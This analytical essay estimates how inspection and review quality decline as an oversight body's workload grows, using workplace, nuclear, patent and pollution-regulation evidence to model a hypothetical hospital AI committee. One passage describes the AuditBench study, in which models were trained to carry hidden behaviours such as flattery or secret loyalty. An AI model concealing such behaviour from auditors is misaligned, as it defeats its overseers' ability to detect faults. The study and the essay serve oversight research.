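An inspector who works 1,600 hours a year and spends 40 hours on each visit can cover 40 sites every year, or 400 sites once a decade. If each visit is half as long, the inspector can cover 800 sites once a decade. An agency can raise its number of sites per inspector by making visits either rarer or shorter, and one may do more harm than the other. Most agencies also visit some sites far more often than others, so the average interval between visits may not match the interval at any real site.

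### How often inspectors visit

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and state agencies enforce workplace safety rules. Inspectors usually go where they expect problems, so a simple comparison of workplaces would have the same selection effect as comparisons in bank supervision.

In California, officials chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for inspection but not inspected. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages or sales.

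In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, the same three researchers (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a federal programme that assigned some inspections at random. They estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, again a fall of 9%. That implies an average of about 27 serious injuries per workplace over the five years without an inspection. The programme targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*.

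Both studies compare one visit with none, so an agency can't use them to decide how soon to return. A second visit might prevent as many injuries as the first, or the inspector might find nothing left to fix.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested more frequent inspections with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had been making fewer visits than its own rules prescribed. The experiment covered 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's summary of the same name. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random.

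Plants in the extra-visit group became more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But they complied only slightly better than the other plants, and average pollution barely changed. A regulator that judged itself by visits and citations would have called the experiment a success, and an AI committee that counts completed reviews could make the same mistake.

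Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits did so little because they went to the wrong plants. The regulator already concentrated its own visits on the plants it expected to pollute most, which might get ten a year, while half of all plants got less than one. Suppose one plant in ten emits several times the legal limit and inspectors already visit it ten times a year. If extra visits are assigned at random, nine in ten will go to the other plants, which have less pollution to cut and little reason to fear a heavy penalty.

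The researchers built a model of this process from 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator. They estimate that the visits the regulator chose cut three times as much pollution as the same number of random visits would have. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that an average extra visit cost the plant only about half as much as an ordinary one, because the regulator largely reserved costly demands for extreme polluters.

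The American results are consistent with this. OSHA's programme picked workplaces at random from a list of dangerous ones, so even these inspections were fairly well targeted.

If inspectors already make their most valuable visits first, each additional visit will achieve less than the average one, so an oversight body that doubles its staff should expect less than double the benefit. An oversight body could also take on more sites with little loss of benefit by dropping its least useful visits, if it knows which those are. Duflo and colleagues found that Gujarat's regulator had poor information on plants' pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A separate experiment in Gujarat tried to improve such information by changing how private auditors are paid.

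### How long each case gets

Patent examination shows what happens when a reviewer has less time, although examiners don't visit sites. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman. The US patent office cuts the allotted time by about 10% to 15% with each promotion, so the most senior examiners get roughly half as long as the most junior.

Frakes and Wasserman studied the effect of these cuts in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* by following individual examiners through a series of promotions. After a promotion, the same person examined applications less thoroughly and granted more of them. Lenient examiners may well be more likely to be promoted, but that can't explain why the same examiner's decisions changed.

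IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that the study covered 1.4 million applications and that examiners near the top of the pay scale had a 29% higher grant rate than those near the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling every examiner's time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

That last figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. Junior examiners already have the most time, so doubling their hours goes beyond anything in the data. A promotion may also change more than the time limit, such as the examiner's confidence. A granted patent also isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers treat most of the extra grants under time pressure as errors because they assume that examiners with enough time usually reach the right decision.

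Examiners err toward granting patents because the law presumes that an application meets the requirements when it arrives. The examiner has to find a reason to refuse it, and an examiner who runs out of time before finding one grants the patent.

The default matters in the same way when an AI committee is short of time. If departments can launch a tool unless the committee objects, tools will be approved by default. If every launch needs the committee's consent, a queue will form, as it did at the health systems that Elion surveyed. The queue is safer for patients if the tools are bad, but it also delays good ones, and departments will press the committee to work faster.

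An inspector's judgment can also vary with the day's schedule. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel studied thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations at a site if the previous site they visited had poor or worsening compliance.

Inspectors also became more lenient as the day went on. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that the number of violations they cited fell by an average of 3.2% with each further inspection. At that rate, an inspector would cite about 9% fewer violations at the day's fourth restaurant than at an equally clean first one. The drop was 5.1% for visits that might run past the end of the shift.

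These effects are smaller than those in the patent study, and a manager can reduce them without hiring anyone. A committee with ten AI tools on its agenda could put the riskiest ones first and avoid starting a difficult case in the last twenty minutes. It could also change the order at each meeting so the same department's tools don't always come last.

### Which sites inspectors choose

An agency that can visit only a small share of its sites depends heavily on choosing the right ones. Johnson and colleagues tested how much better OSHA could have chosen which workplaces to inspect. They used machine learning to predict what would happen at each workplace with and without an inspection, then compared two ways of ranking the workplaces.

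An inspectorate can rank workplaces by how many injuries it expects at each one or by how many injuries a visit would prevent. Suppose it expects 40 serious injuries at a foundry and 20 at a warehouse. An inspection would prevent only one of the foundry's injuries, because the work is dangerous even when the foundry follows every rule, but it would prevent four at the warehouse. The inspector should go to the warehouse because the visit would prevent more injuries there, even though the foundry is more dangerous.

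OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had ranked workplaces by how many injuries a visit would prevent. Doubling its inspectors would bring the same gain, if the new inspectors were as effective as the existing ones. Ranking workplaces by how many injuries they were expected to have would have worked nearly as well. This is encouraging for AI oversight bodies, which have no randomized experiments to show where a review helps most. A hospital, for example, could at least estimate which AI tools are likely to do the most harm.

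These estimates are based on OSHA's past choices, and employers might behave differently if they knew how the agency ranked them. An agency that relies on reported injuries rewards firms for not reporting them. A University of Pennsylvania researcher, writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, argues that targeting by injury rate sends OSHA to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms with high reported rates that follow the rules. It also misses firms with inaccurate records, or with hazards that haven't seriously hurt anyone yet. The researcher proposes looking for other warning signs, such as financial trouble or violations of unrelated regulations.

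Many workplace injuries and illnesses may go unreported. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* summarises an annual report by the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Employers reported nearly 3.1 million injuries and illnesses in 2024, but the AFL-CIO estimates that 5 to 7.5 million occur each year in private industry. If that estimate is right, about 40% to 60% of cases are missing from the official figures.

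An AI committee that uses incident reports to choose what to review has the same problem. A nurse may not know that a wrong discharge letter came from an AI tool, and a department may file the most reports because its staff are the most careful.

A few random reviews would help the committee find what its risk ranking misses. The Gujarat results suggest that most of these reviews would find little, so they should take only a small share of the committee's time. But if a random check of ten tools ranked as low-risk found two serious faults, the committee would know it couldn't trust the ranking.

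### Workplaces and nuclear plants

OSHA and its state partners have one of the highest numbers of sites per inspector of any inspectorate. EHS Today reports that they now have 1,651 inspectors for 12 million workplaces, or about 7,300 each. In 1991 they had 1,953 inspectors for 6.5 million workplaces, or about 3,300 each. Federal inspectors would now need 191 years to visit every workplace they cover, compared with 84 years in 1991.

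The AFL-CIO has an interest in making these numbers look bad, but estimates that count fewer workplaces lead to a similar conclusion. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) puts the total at 8 million workplaces and says that OSHA and the states can visit less than 1% of them a year. Inspectors are likely to visit a dangerous factory much sooner than a quiet office.

Inspections this rare can't deter much unless the penalties are severe. The average federal penalty for a serious violation was $4,678 in the 2025 fiscal year. For an employer with a 1-in-191 chance of a visit each year, the expected fine is about $24 a year, probably less than the cost of fixing the hazard. An AI oversight body that can switch off a deployment can make a stronger threat, so it might be able to visit less often and still deter violations.

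At the other extreme, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. They visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns.

The NRC arrived at this ratio gradually. LegiStorm's *Is It Working*, an early review of the programme, describes a trial that began in 1974 with two inspectors covering four reactor sites. The NRC introduced resident inspectors in 1978 and soon decided that some sites needed more than one. According to an early NRC report, Congress worried that a single resident might not understand every part of a plant, and that daily contact with its staff might erode the resident's objectivity. Visiting specialists help fill the gaps in residents' knowledge. To keep residents objective, the NRC discourages them from socialising with plant employees and reassigns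 them after at most seven years.

Resident inspectors do only part of the inspection work, which the NRC measures in hours per site. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed cutting the yearly total from 2,018 hours to 1,245.

| | US workplaces | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 1,651 | At least two residents per plant, plus visiting specialists |
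| Sites per inspector | About 7,300 | Half a plant or less |
| Inspectors' time per site per year | About 15 minutes | 2,018 hours before the 2026 changes, 1,245 as proposed |
| Main source | EHS Today | NRC; King |

The 15-minute figure is based on an assumed 1,800 working hours a year for each workplace inspector. It includes travel and paperwork, while the NRC figures cover only direct inspection, so the gap in direct inspection time is wider than the table shows.

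The possible size of a single accident explains most of the difference. A serious reactor accident could harm people across a whole region, while an accident at most workplaces hurts one person or a few. Workplace injuries are also common enough that OSHA can count them and send inspectors where the numbers are high. Reactor accidents are so rare that the NRC has to look instead for the small faults that could lead to one.

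The allocation is hard to defend on deaths alone. The AFL-CIO counts 5,070 American workers who died of traumatic injuries in 2024, far more than the country's nuclear plants have ever killed in a year. But close inspection may be partly responsible for the plants' good record, so that record doesn't prove the inspectors were unnecessary.

The dispute over the cuts centres on that uncertainty. King, the NRC's executive director for operations, argues that safer plants need less inspection. Since 2000, the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60%, and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* supports most of the proposal but points out that inspection hours peaked near 2,400 per site between 2007 and 2012. Some of the improvement therefore came in years when inspection was heavier than King's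 comparison with 2000 implies.

King and Crowell also disagreed about whether to keep periodic team visits. One part of the programme checks whether plants find and fix their own problems. Over ten years it produced 972 findings, of which 12 had more than very low safety significance. None of those 12 came from the team that visits every two years, and King reports that inspectors were more likely to find significant faults in their daily work or yearly follow-ups. He proposed ending the team visits. Crowell replied that the visits are meant to check whether a plant's own system for catching problems works, and that someone from outside the site should make that check.

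The Commission kept the team but cut it by two members and reduced its visits to one every three years, according to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). It also cut engineering inspections by more than King had proposed. He wanted to replace the existing inspections, which averaged 280 hours a year, with a yearly inspection of 175 hours. The Commission decided to hold the new inspection only every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year, although Crowell had called a yearly check essential. Each plant will still have at least two resident inspectors, according to the NRC (2026).

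It will be difficult to tell from the number of findings whether the cuts do harm. Findings fell to a low in 2020, which King attributes to pandemic restrictions on inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. A fall in findings can therefore simply mean that inspectors are looking less. NRC staff told CNN that they had "found stuff the plants did not find". The NRC is also raising the threshold for recording minor faults, which will reduce the count even if nothing changes at the plants. It aims to complete a review of the new programme in December 2028.

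Crowell also recalled the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Investigators concluded that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to those already running. He sees the same risk now, as the industry's interest turns to new reactors. Hospital AI committees mostly review tools before launch, so they could easily neglect the ones already in use.

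### Inspecting AI deployments

A single hospital may need both kinds of inspection. A tool that transcribes staff meetings could go years between checks, while one that looks for bleeding in the brain needs someone to follow its results every week. The more harm one failure could do, and the less likely anyone is to report it, the closer a deployment's oversight should be to the nuclear end of the range. Whether AI companies need resident overseers is a separate question.

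Remote access makes AI deployments much easier to inspect than factories. A hospital's governance staff could read fifty discharge letters a week from their desks. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that inspectors will work remotely when documents and interviews are enough. But resident inspectors, who work on site, also see things that nobody has written down. Someone checking the CT tool from another building could verify its scores without discovering that the night-shift radiologists had stopped looking at them.

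Logs show AI inspectors what happened between visits, while a restaurant inspector may see only a kitchen that was cleaned for the visit. If a hospital keeps its AI-written letters, an inspector can sample them from any day of the year, but a clinician has to compare them with the patients' records to find any drugs the letters left out. If the vendor supplies the logs, the inspector relies on the vendor's honesty, much as OSHA relies on employers to report injuries.

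Frequent updates make AI harder to inspect. A guard that an employer fits to a machine after an OSHA visit may protect workers for years, but a vendor may replace an AI model within months of its review. King justified fewer engineering hours partly by noting that nuclear plants now tend to preserve their existing designs. AI vendors tend to modify theirs, so a yearly inspection could be out of date a week later. It would be better to inspect a high-risk deployment whenever its model changes.

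That creates a surge in work when many deployments share a base model. The NRC expects its resident inspectors to help with surges at their own sites, because the 2026 changes free some of their time while probably reducing the number of regional inspectors. Crowell warns, however, that people with only short training can't easily replace specialists. An AI committee could also set aside some staff time for surges, but it would need staff with the right skills, since a lawyer with spare time won't be much help in testing a model.

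Inspectors can also avoid repeating some work. Some nuclear companies run parts of their emergency planning centrally for several plants, and King's proposal would have the NRC inspect those parts only once per inspection period. Testing a shared base model once saves work in the same way, but each AI tool still needs its own checks, just as each nuclear plant keeps its own resident inspectors.

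## How does oversight quality fall as one body takes on more AI systems?

Supervision of banks, companies and factories gets worse when overseers run short of time, but none of that evidence provides a figure for AI. An estimate for AI has to combine a few measurements with many guesses. An imaginary hospital committee can serve as the example, as long as each guess is labelled so that readers who disagree with it can substitute another number and recalculate.

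### Counting deployments

Suppose a hospital runs ten deployments on one language model. A committee that counts them as one system will approve the model and may never look at the ten uses, while a committee that counts them as ten systems will test the same model ten times.

The ten deployments share the model's knowledge, its habits (such as inventing a plausible dose), its security weaknesses and the date of its next update. They differ in their instructions, tools, data and users. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in repeated steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into the model, a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions, and a "scaffold" that connects it to tools and memory. Two agents can share all of these parts or only the model. The report advises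 organisations to record which agents share a base model, extra training data or a style of instructions. A hospital could do this by adding three columns to its inventory.

For workload, then, the committee needs two counts:

yearly hours = (hours per base model × base models) + (hours per deployment × deployments)

The committee also needs to know whether deployments that share a model will go wrong at the same time, because that determines how much work can arrive at once.

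### Do deployments on one model fail together?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, and that separately developed models may have the same weaknesses. Good experimental evidence now supports both points.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another, and scored the results by fixed rules. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. If each agent had failed independently on a tenth of its tasks, that share would have been about 5%. Giving one agent a different model made joint failures significantly less common. Choosing that model from another vendor brought no clear further improvement.

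The 90% figure is probably close to the maximum, because the two agents worked on the same task and the second received the first one's output. A hospital's letter-writing assistant and its message-answering assistant do different jobs, so many of their mistakes will be unrelated.

Other researchers give many models the same questions and measure the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.9 between two answers from the same model on estimation problems. Between different models, it was about 0.6 in most of the paper's tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically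 0.1 to 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics to turn such correlations into a count. If k systems have an average error correlation of r, their errors vary about as much as those of

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent systems. With r at 0 the answer is k, and with r at 1 it is always 1. However many systems there are, the answer can't exceed 1/r. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to classify pairs of sentences and found an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

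| Systems compared | Error correlation | Ten systems are worth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one small model | About 0.9 | 1.1 | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* |
| Models from three companies, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |
| Judges from one model family | 0.53 | 1.7 | *SynthAVE* |
| Judges mostly from different families | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
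| Human forecasters | 0.1–0.3 | 2.7–5.3 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |

The formula measures how far one mistake predicts another, not how much work a committee has. A committee with ten deployments on one model still has ten systems to review, not 1.1, because each has its own instructions and data to check. The formula also comes from systems answering identical questions, which real deployments don't do, so their correlations should be lower.

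Having different vendors is weak evidence that two models behave differently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Newer models are far more accurate than the ones in this study, so their errors may overlap even more.

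Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About a fifth of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the models' rankings were unrelated. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, but employers using similar models can clearly reject the same people repeatedly. In a hospital, a patient with an unusual history could likewise get a wrong answer from the message assistant and then a wrong discharge letter.

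### A worked estimate

The imaginary committee has five part-time members and two full-time staff.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Members' time | 5 × 200 hours a year | Assumed; an average company directorship took 228 hours in 2011 |
| Number of staff | 2 | Measured; over three-quarters of health systems in Elion's survey had two or fewer |
| Hours per staff member | 1,600 a year | Assumed |
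| Time lost to administration and training | 20% | Assumed |
| Routine review | 100 hours per deployment a year | Assumed |
| Incident work | 20 hours per deployment a year | Assumed |
| Testing a base model once for all its uses | 200 hours a year | Assumed |
| Routine review when that test exists | 30 hours per deployment a year | Assumed |
| Work after a shared model fails | 40 hours per affected deployment | Assumed |

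The members and staff have 4,200 hours a year between them, or 3,360 after the 20% loss, which is about 65 a week. If they review every deployment from scratch, at 120 hours each, the committee can cover 28.

Now suppose the deployments run on four base models. Testing each model once takes 800 hours in total and leaves 2,560. Each deployment then needs 30 hours of routine review and 20 of incident work, so the committee can cover 51. The shared test takes 200 hours per model and removes 70 hours of work per deployment, so it saves time for any model with at least three deployments.

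The 100-hour figure could easily be wrong, even for systems that look alike. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If the committee's review hours varied in the same proportion, a deployment like the more demanding system would take 132 hours instead of 100, and the committee could cover 22 such deployments instead of 28.

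Sharing base models also means that one fault can affect many deployments at once, which the span of 51 doesn't reflect. With four base models, each supports about 13 deployments. If one model develops a fault, the committee has 13 deployments to investigate at 40 hours each, or 520 hours, which is eight weeks of its entire capacity. The yearly budget includes enough time for this, with 1,020 hours for incidents across the 51 deployments, but patients can't wait eight weeks for the committee to finish. The committee could pause all 13 deployments in an afternoon if it had the authority, but clinicians would then have to write their own letters until the investigation ended.

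Spreading the deployments over more models makes each surge smaller and the committee's span narrower:

| Base models | Deployments the committee can cover | Most that one model's fault can affect | Hours to investigate | Weeks of full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 | 2,520 | 39 |
| 4 | 51 | 13 | 520 | 8 |
| 8 | 35 | 5 | 200 | 3 |
| 10 | 27 | 3 | 120 | 2 |

These figures assume that the deployments are spread evenly. At ten models, the committee does slightly worse than if it had reviewed everything separately. The smaller surge figures are also optimistic, because the correlation studies suggest that a weakness in one model often appears in others. A hospital that buys from eight vendors therefore pays for eight reviews but gets much less protection than it would if the models' weaknesses were unrelated.

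### How the chance of finding a fault falls

A committee that has reached its calculated span will probably keep accepting deployments and give each one less time. We can estimate the effect on its reviews with a formula used by professional searchers.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains how likely an aircraft is to spot a boat somewhere in a large area. The aircraft can see a strip of sea on either side of its path. If it flies at random, each short stretch of flight covers a small fraction of the area, and the chance of missing the boat altogether is the product of the chances of missing it on each stretch. The probability of finding the boat is therefore 1 − exp(−C), where C is the full width the aircraft can see times the distance it flies, divided by the size of the area.

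For an AI review, suppose that an hour's work covers one-fiftieth of everything in a deployment that could hide a serious fault. The chance of missing the fault is 49/50 after one hour and (49/50) multiplied by itself h times after h hours, which is very close to exp(−h/50). So:

chance of finding the fault = 1 − exp(−h/50)

h = 3,360 ÷ span

After 50 hours the reviewers have done enough checking to cover the whole deployment once, but they have looked at some parts twice and others not at all, so their chance is 63%. The 50 is an assumption. To keep the example simple, suppose as well that every deployment has exactly one serious fault and that the committee spends all its hours looking for faults, divided equally:

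| Span | Hours per deployment | Chance of finding the fault | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 120 | 91% | 25 | 3 |
| 56 | 60 | 70% | 39 | 17 |
| 112 | 30 | 45% | 51 | 61 |
| 224 | 15 | 26% | 58 | 166 |

The committee finds more than twice as many faults at a span of 224 as at 28. Its annual report would show record results, even though the chance that a typical deployment keeps its fault had risen from 9% to 74%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the general point that when reviewers have too little time for the volume of work, more errors go undetected, but the institution responds only to the errors it detects.

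In this model, the committee finds at most one fault per 50 hours of review on average, so it can expect to find at most about 67 faults in 3,360 hours, however many deployments it takes on.

A methodical review would find more faults than the formula predicts. The U.S. Coast Guard treats random search as a lower limit for organised search. The upper limit is a perfect sensor that sweeps the area in parallel lines without overlap. Reviewers who matched this upper limit would find every fault in 50 hours, 60% in 30 hours and 30% in 15. Good method therefore helps a lot when the committee has 60 hours per deployment but very little when it has 15, because 15 hours leaves most of the deployment unchecked.

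In another respect, the formula is too generous. Search planners distinguish detecting an object from recognising it, since a radar operator may see a blip without knowing that it is the missing boat. Similarly, a reviewer can read a discharge letter without noticing that a drug is missing. Reading more letters won't help if the reviewer doesn't know what the patient was taking.

At the span of 51, the committee spends 200 hours testing each base model, which by the formula gives it a 98% chance of finding a serious fault there. It spends 30 hours on each deployment's own instructions, tools and data, where its chance is 45%. If reviewers used to spend 70 of the original 100 hours on the model and 30 on the deployment's own parts, their chance of finding a fault in those parts hasn't changed. If they used to spend 60 hours on those parts, it has fallen from 70% to 45%. A committee should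 therefore check how its reviewers spend their time before it counts on the time saved by a shared test.

### How much does the 50-hour assumption matter?

Nobody has measured how many hours it takes to find a serious fault in a hospital's AI. Research on software design gives some support for the shape of the curve. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, examined 11 studies of people looking for features that made an interface hard to use. The share of problems found rose with the number of evaluators almost exactly as a formula of this kind predicts. Adding evaluators isn't quite the same as giving one committee more hours, since a new person brings a different perspective. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought the exponential curve was fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit for some other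 kinds of search.

The steepness of the curve varied much more than its shape. The chance that one evaluator would find a typical problem ranged from 12% to 58% across studies. Skill explained much of this variation. For a telephone banking system, the chance was 21% for non-specialists, 38% for usability specialists and 58% for usability specialists who also knew that type of interface. By the formula, the committee would need almost four non-specialists to match one person with both kinds of expertise.

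Faults in AI models vary even more in how hard they are to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and sent an AI investigator to find them. With ordinary chat tools and a fixed limit on how much it could write, the investigator identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. On the search formula, the second would take about nine times as long to find. Better tools raised the overall success rate from 35.5% to 58%, roughly equivalent to halving the hours needed. The conversion is rough because each rate is an average over models trained in different ways.

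The committee's results under different assumptions would be:

| Hours in the formula | Span 28 | Span 56 | Span 112 | Span 224 | Widest span with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99% | 91% | 70% | 45% | 83 |
| 50 | 91% | 70% | 45% | 26% | 41 |
| 100 | 70% | 45% | 26% | 14% | 20 |
| Half the faults 25, half 225 | 70% | 57% | 41% | 26% | 16 |

Doubling the hours in the formula has the same effect as doubling the span. The limit for a committee that wants an 80% chance of finding each fault therefore depends on an unknown number, and could be anywhere from 20 to 83 deployments.

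The bottom row uses the ninefold difference from *AuditBench*. With 15 hours per deployment, this committee does as well as one whose faults all have a constant of 50. With 120 hours, it finds only 70% of faults, compared with 91%, because it has already found nearly all the easy ones and makes slow progress on the rest. Real faults almost certainly vary in difficulty, so this row is probably more realistic than the others. If so, a committee that measures its success on quick reviews will overestimate what longer ones can achieve. Moderate overload would also reduce detection less than the simple curve suggests, but only because the committee was already missing more faults.

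### Queues

A yearly total of hours also hides how long departments wait for an answer. Suppose that requests arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and some reviews last much longer than others. In queueing theory, the standard result is:

mean time to a decision = mean review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the reviewer's time that the work fills. At 80% utilisation, getting a decision takes five times as long as the review itself, and at 95% it takes 20 times as long. Delays grow because the reviewer can't save unused hours from a quiet week for a busy one, so backlogs take longer to clear when there is less spare time.

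If the committee works on one file at a time, a 100-hour review takes about a week and a half. At 80% utilisation, a department would wait an average of nearly eight weeks for a decision, and at 95% about 31 weeks. These figures are somewhat pessimistic. If every review took the same time, the average wait would be 3 and 10.5 times the length of a review, instead of 5 and 20 times. The committee can also schedule yearly reviews of existing deployments well ahead, though new requests and incidents are harder to schedule.

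The spans of 28 and 51 are flawed because both use every hour the committee has. At 100% utilisation, the queue in the formula grows without limit. If the committee keeps a fifth of its time free, it can cover 22 deployments with separate reviews or 37 with shared ones.

The committee needs spare time most after a surge in work. If ordinary work fills 80% of its hours, it has about 13 hours a week left over, and a 520-hour investigation will take 40 weeks. If ordinary work fills 95%, the same investigation will take about three years, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then.

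Many real committees are already past 100% of capacity. Elion's ratio of three submissions for every two decisions is 150%, so the backlog never clears. A hospital system with 60 submissions and 40 decisions a year would have 60 undecided requests after three years, or 18 months' work. Reordering the requests could get the important ones decided sooner, but it wouldn't shorten the list. In practice, some departments will give up and others may launch without approval, so the queue could stop growing even as the committee's control weakened.

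### How does the curve compare with banks, directors and inspectors?

Patent examination is the closest measured equivalent. An examiner of AI patents gets about 45 hours per application at one of the junior grades and 23 at the top grade. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that when examiners' hours halve, their grant rate rises by 9 to 19 percentage points. On the committee's curve with a constant of 50, halving the hours lowers the chance of finding a fault by 19 to 25 percentage points.

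Not every extra grant is a mistake, though. If they all were, and half of all applications deserved refusal, a rise of 9 to 19 percentage points in the grant rate would mean that examiners missed an extra 18 to 38 of every 100 bad applications. That range is consistent with the committee's curve and with many others.

The patent study shows more about which work suffers. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which require piecing together several documents. An overloaded AI committee would probably also drop its slowest checks first. It might stop comparing letters with patients' records but still confirm that the department had filled in the form.

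Eisenbach and colleagues also assumed diminishing returns, so their study of bank supervision doesn't separately test that assumption. But they found that extra hours lowered the chance of severe stress much more at the riskiest banks than on average. The committee in the example divides its hours equally. Suppose it has 112 deployments and instead gives 80% of its hours to the 28 riskiest. Its chance of finding a fault in any one of those rises from 45% to 85%, while its chance for each of the others falls to 15%. This is worthwhile if the committee has correctly identified the riskiest deployments.

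Extra inspections achieved little in Gujarat because inspectors were already visiting the worst plants. Similarly, a committee that starts with its most suspicious evidence would find more in its early hours than the curve predicts, and lose less when hours are scarce. The curve also covers only the detection of faults, and the extra citations in Gujarat showed that detecting a fault does not ensure that anyone fixes it.

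Fund directors could handle many funds partly because the work was so similar. A committee may likewise need fewer hours per deployment as it reviews more of the same kind. The curve keeps the constant at 50 no matter how many radiology tools the committee has already reviewed, so it overstates the decline in oversight quality for a group of similar deployments.

It may understate the decline for a varied group, because it assumes that departments behave the same whether or not anyone is watching them. When most of the supervisors in the Dallas region resigned, the savings banks they had supervised took on more risk. If hospital departments test their tools less carefully once they notice that the committee approves everything, each deployment will have more faults for the committee to miss.

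### Signs that a body has passed its limit

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for a state in which AI systems act faster than people can check them. Reviewers come to trust the output, approve it by reflex, and eventually lose the knowledge they need to disagree with it. This can go on for a long time before any failure gets through. The danger is widespread because people are the main check on most AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

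Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking several measures of strain. Together with the estimate above, they suggest these signs for an AI committee:

- The oldest undecided request gets older every month, which means that requests are arriving faster than decisions.
- Hours per deployment fall below the minimum that the committee set for itself.
- Total findings rise while findings per deployment fall, as they do in the example when the span grows.
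- Members approve more files per hour, or open long files only briefly before voting.
- Refusals, added conditions and referrals to specialists become rarer, with no sign that departments are submitting better proposals.
- The committee accepts new versions of a model without repeating the tests.
- After an incident, members postpone the reviews of other deployments and don't return to them.

None of these is conclusive. Findings per deployment also fall when deployments get safer, and a fast approval may be the right response to a fifth copy of the same tool. Hours are at least easy to record. Chan and colleagues, writing about AI research, list time allocation among the easier measures for a company to start collecting. They rate a more direct measure, reviewing past work to see what oversight missed, as the most laborious of their oversight measures.

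A committee can also test itself with planted faults. Staff could remove a drug from a few discharge letters, mix those letters into the reviewers' usual samples, and count how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing that count with how many reviewers catch when they have plenty of time, since the difference is due to workload and not to the difficulty of the fault. The test needs a fair number of planted faults, because with only ten, a committee whose true detection rate has dropped to 70% will still catch at least nine about 15% of the time.

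To estimate how many faults remain when nobody has planted any, two people can review the same deployment separately and compare lists. If they find six faults each on average and nine different ones between them, the deployment probably has about 12 by Nielsen and Landauer's method, which leaves three to find. If they find nearly all the same faults, few should be left. An estimate from only two reviewers is very unreliable, and it will be too low if both have the same blind spots. Two AI reviewers that run on the same model would be an especially bad choice for this test, because they could agree on almost everything and miss the same faults.

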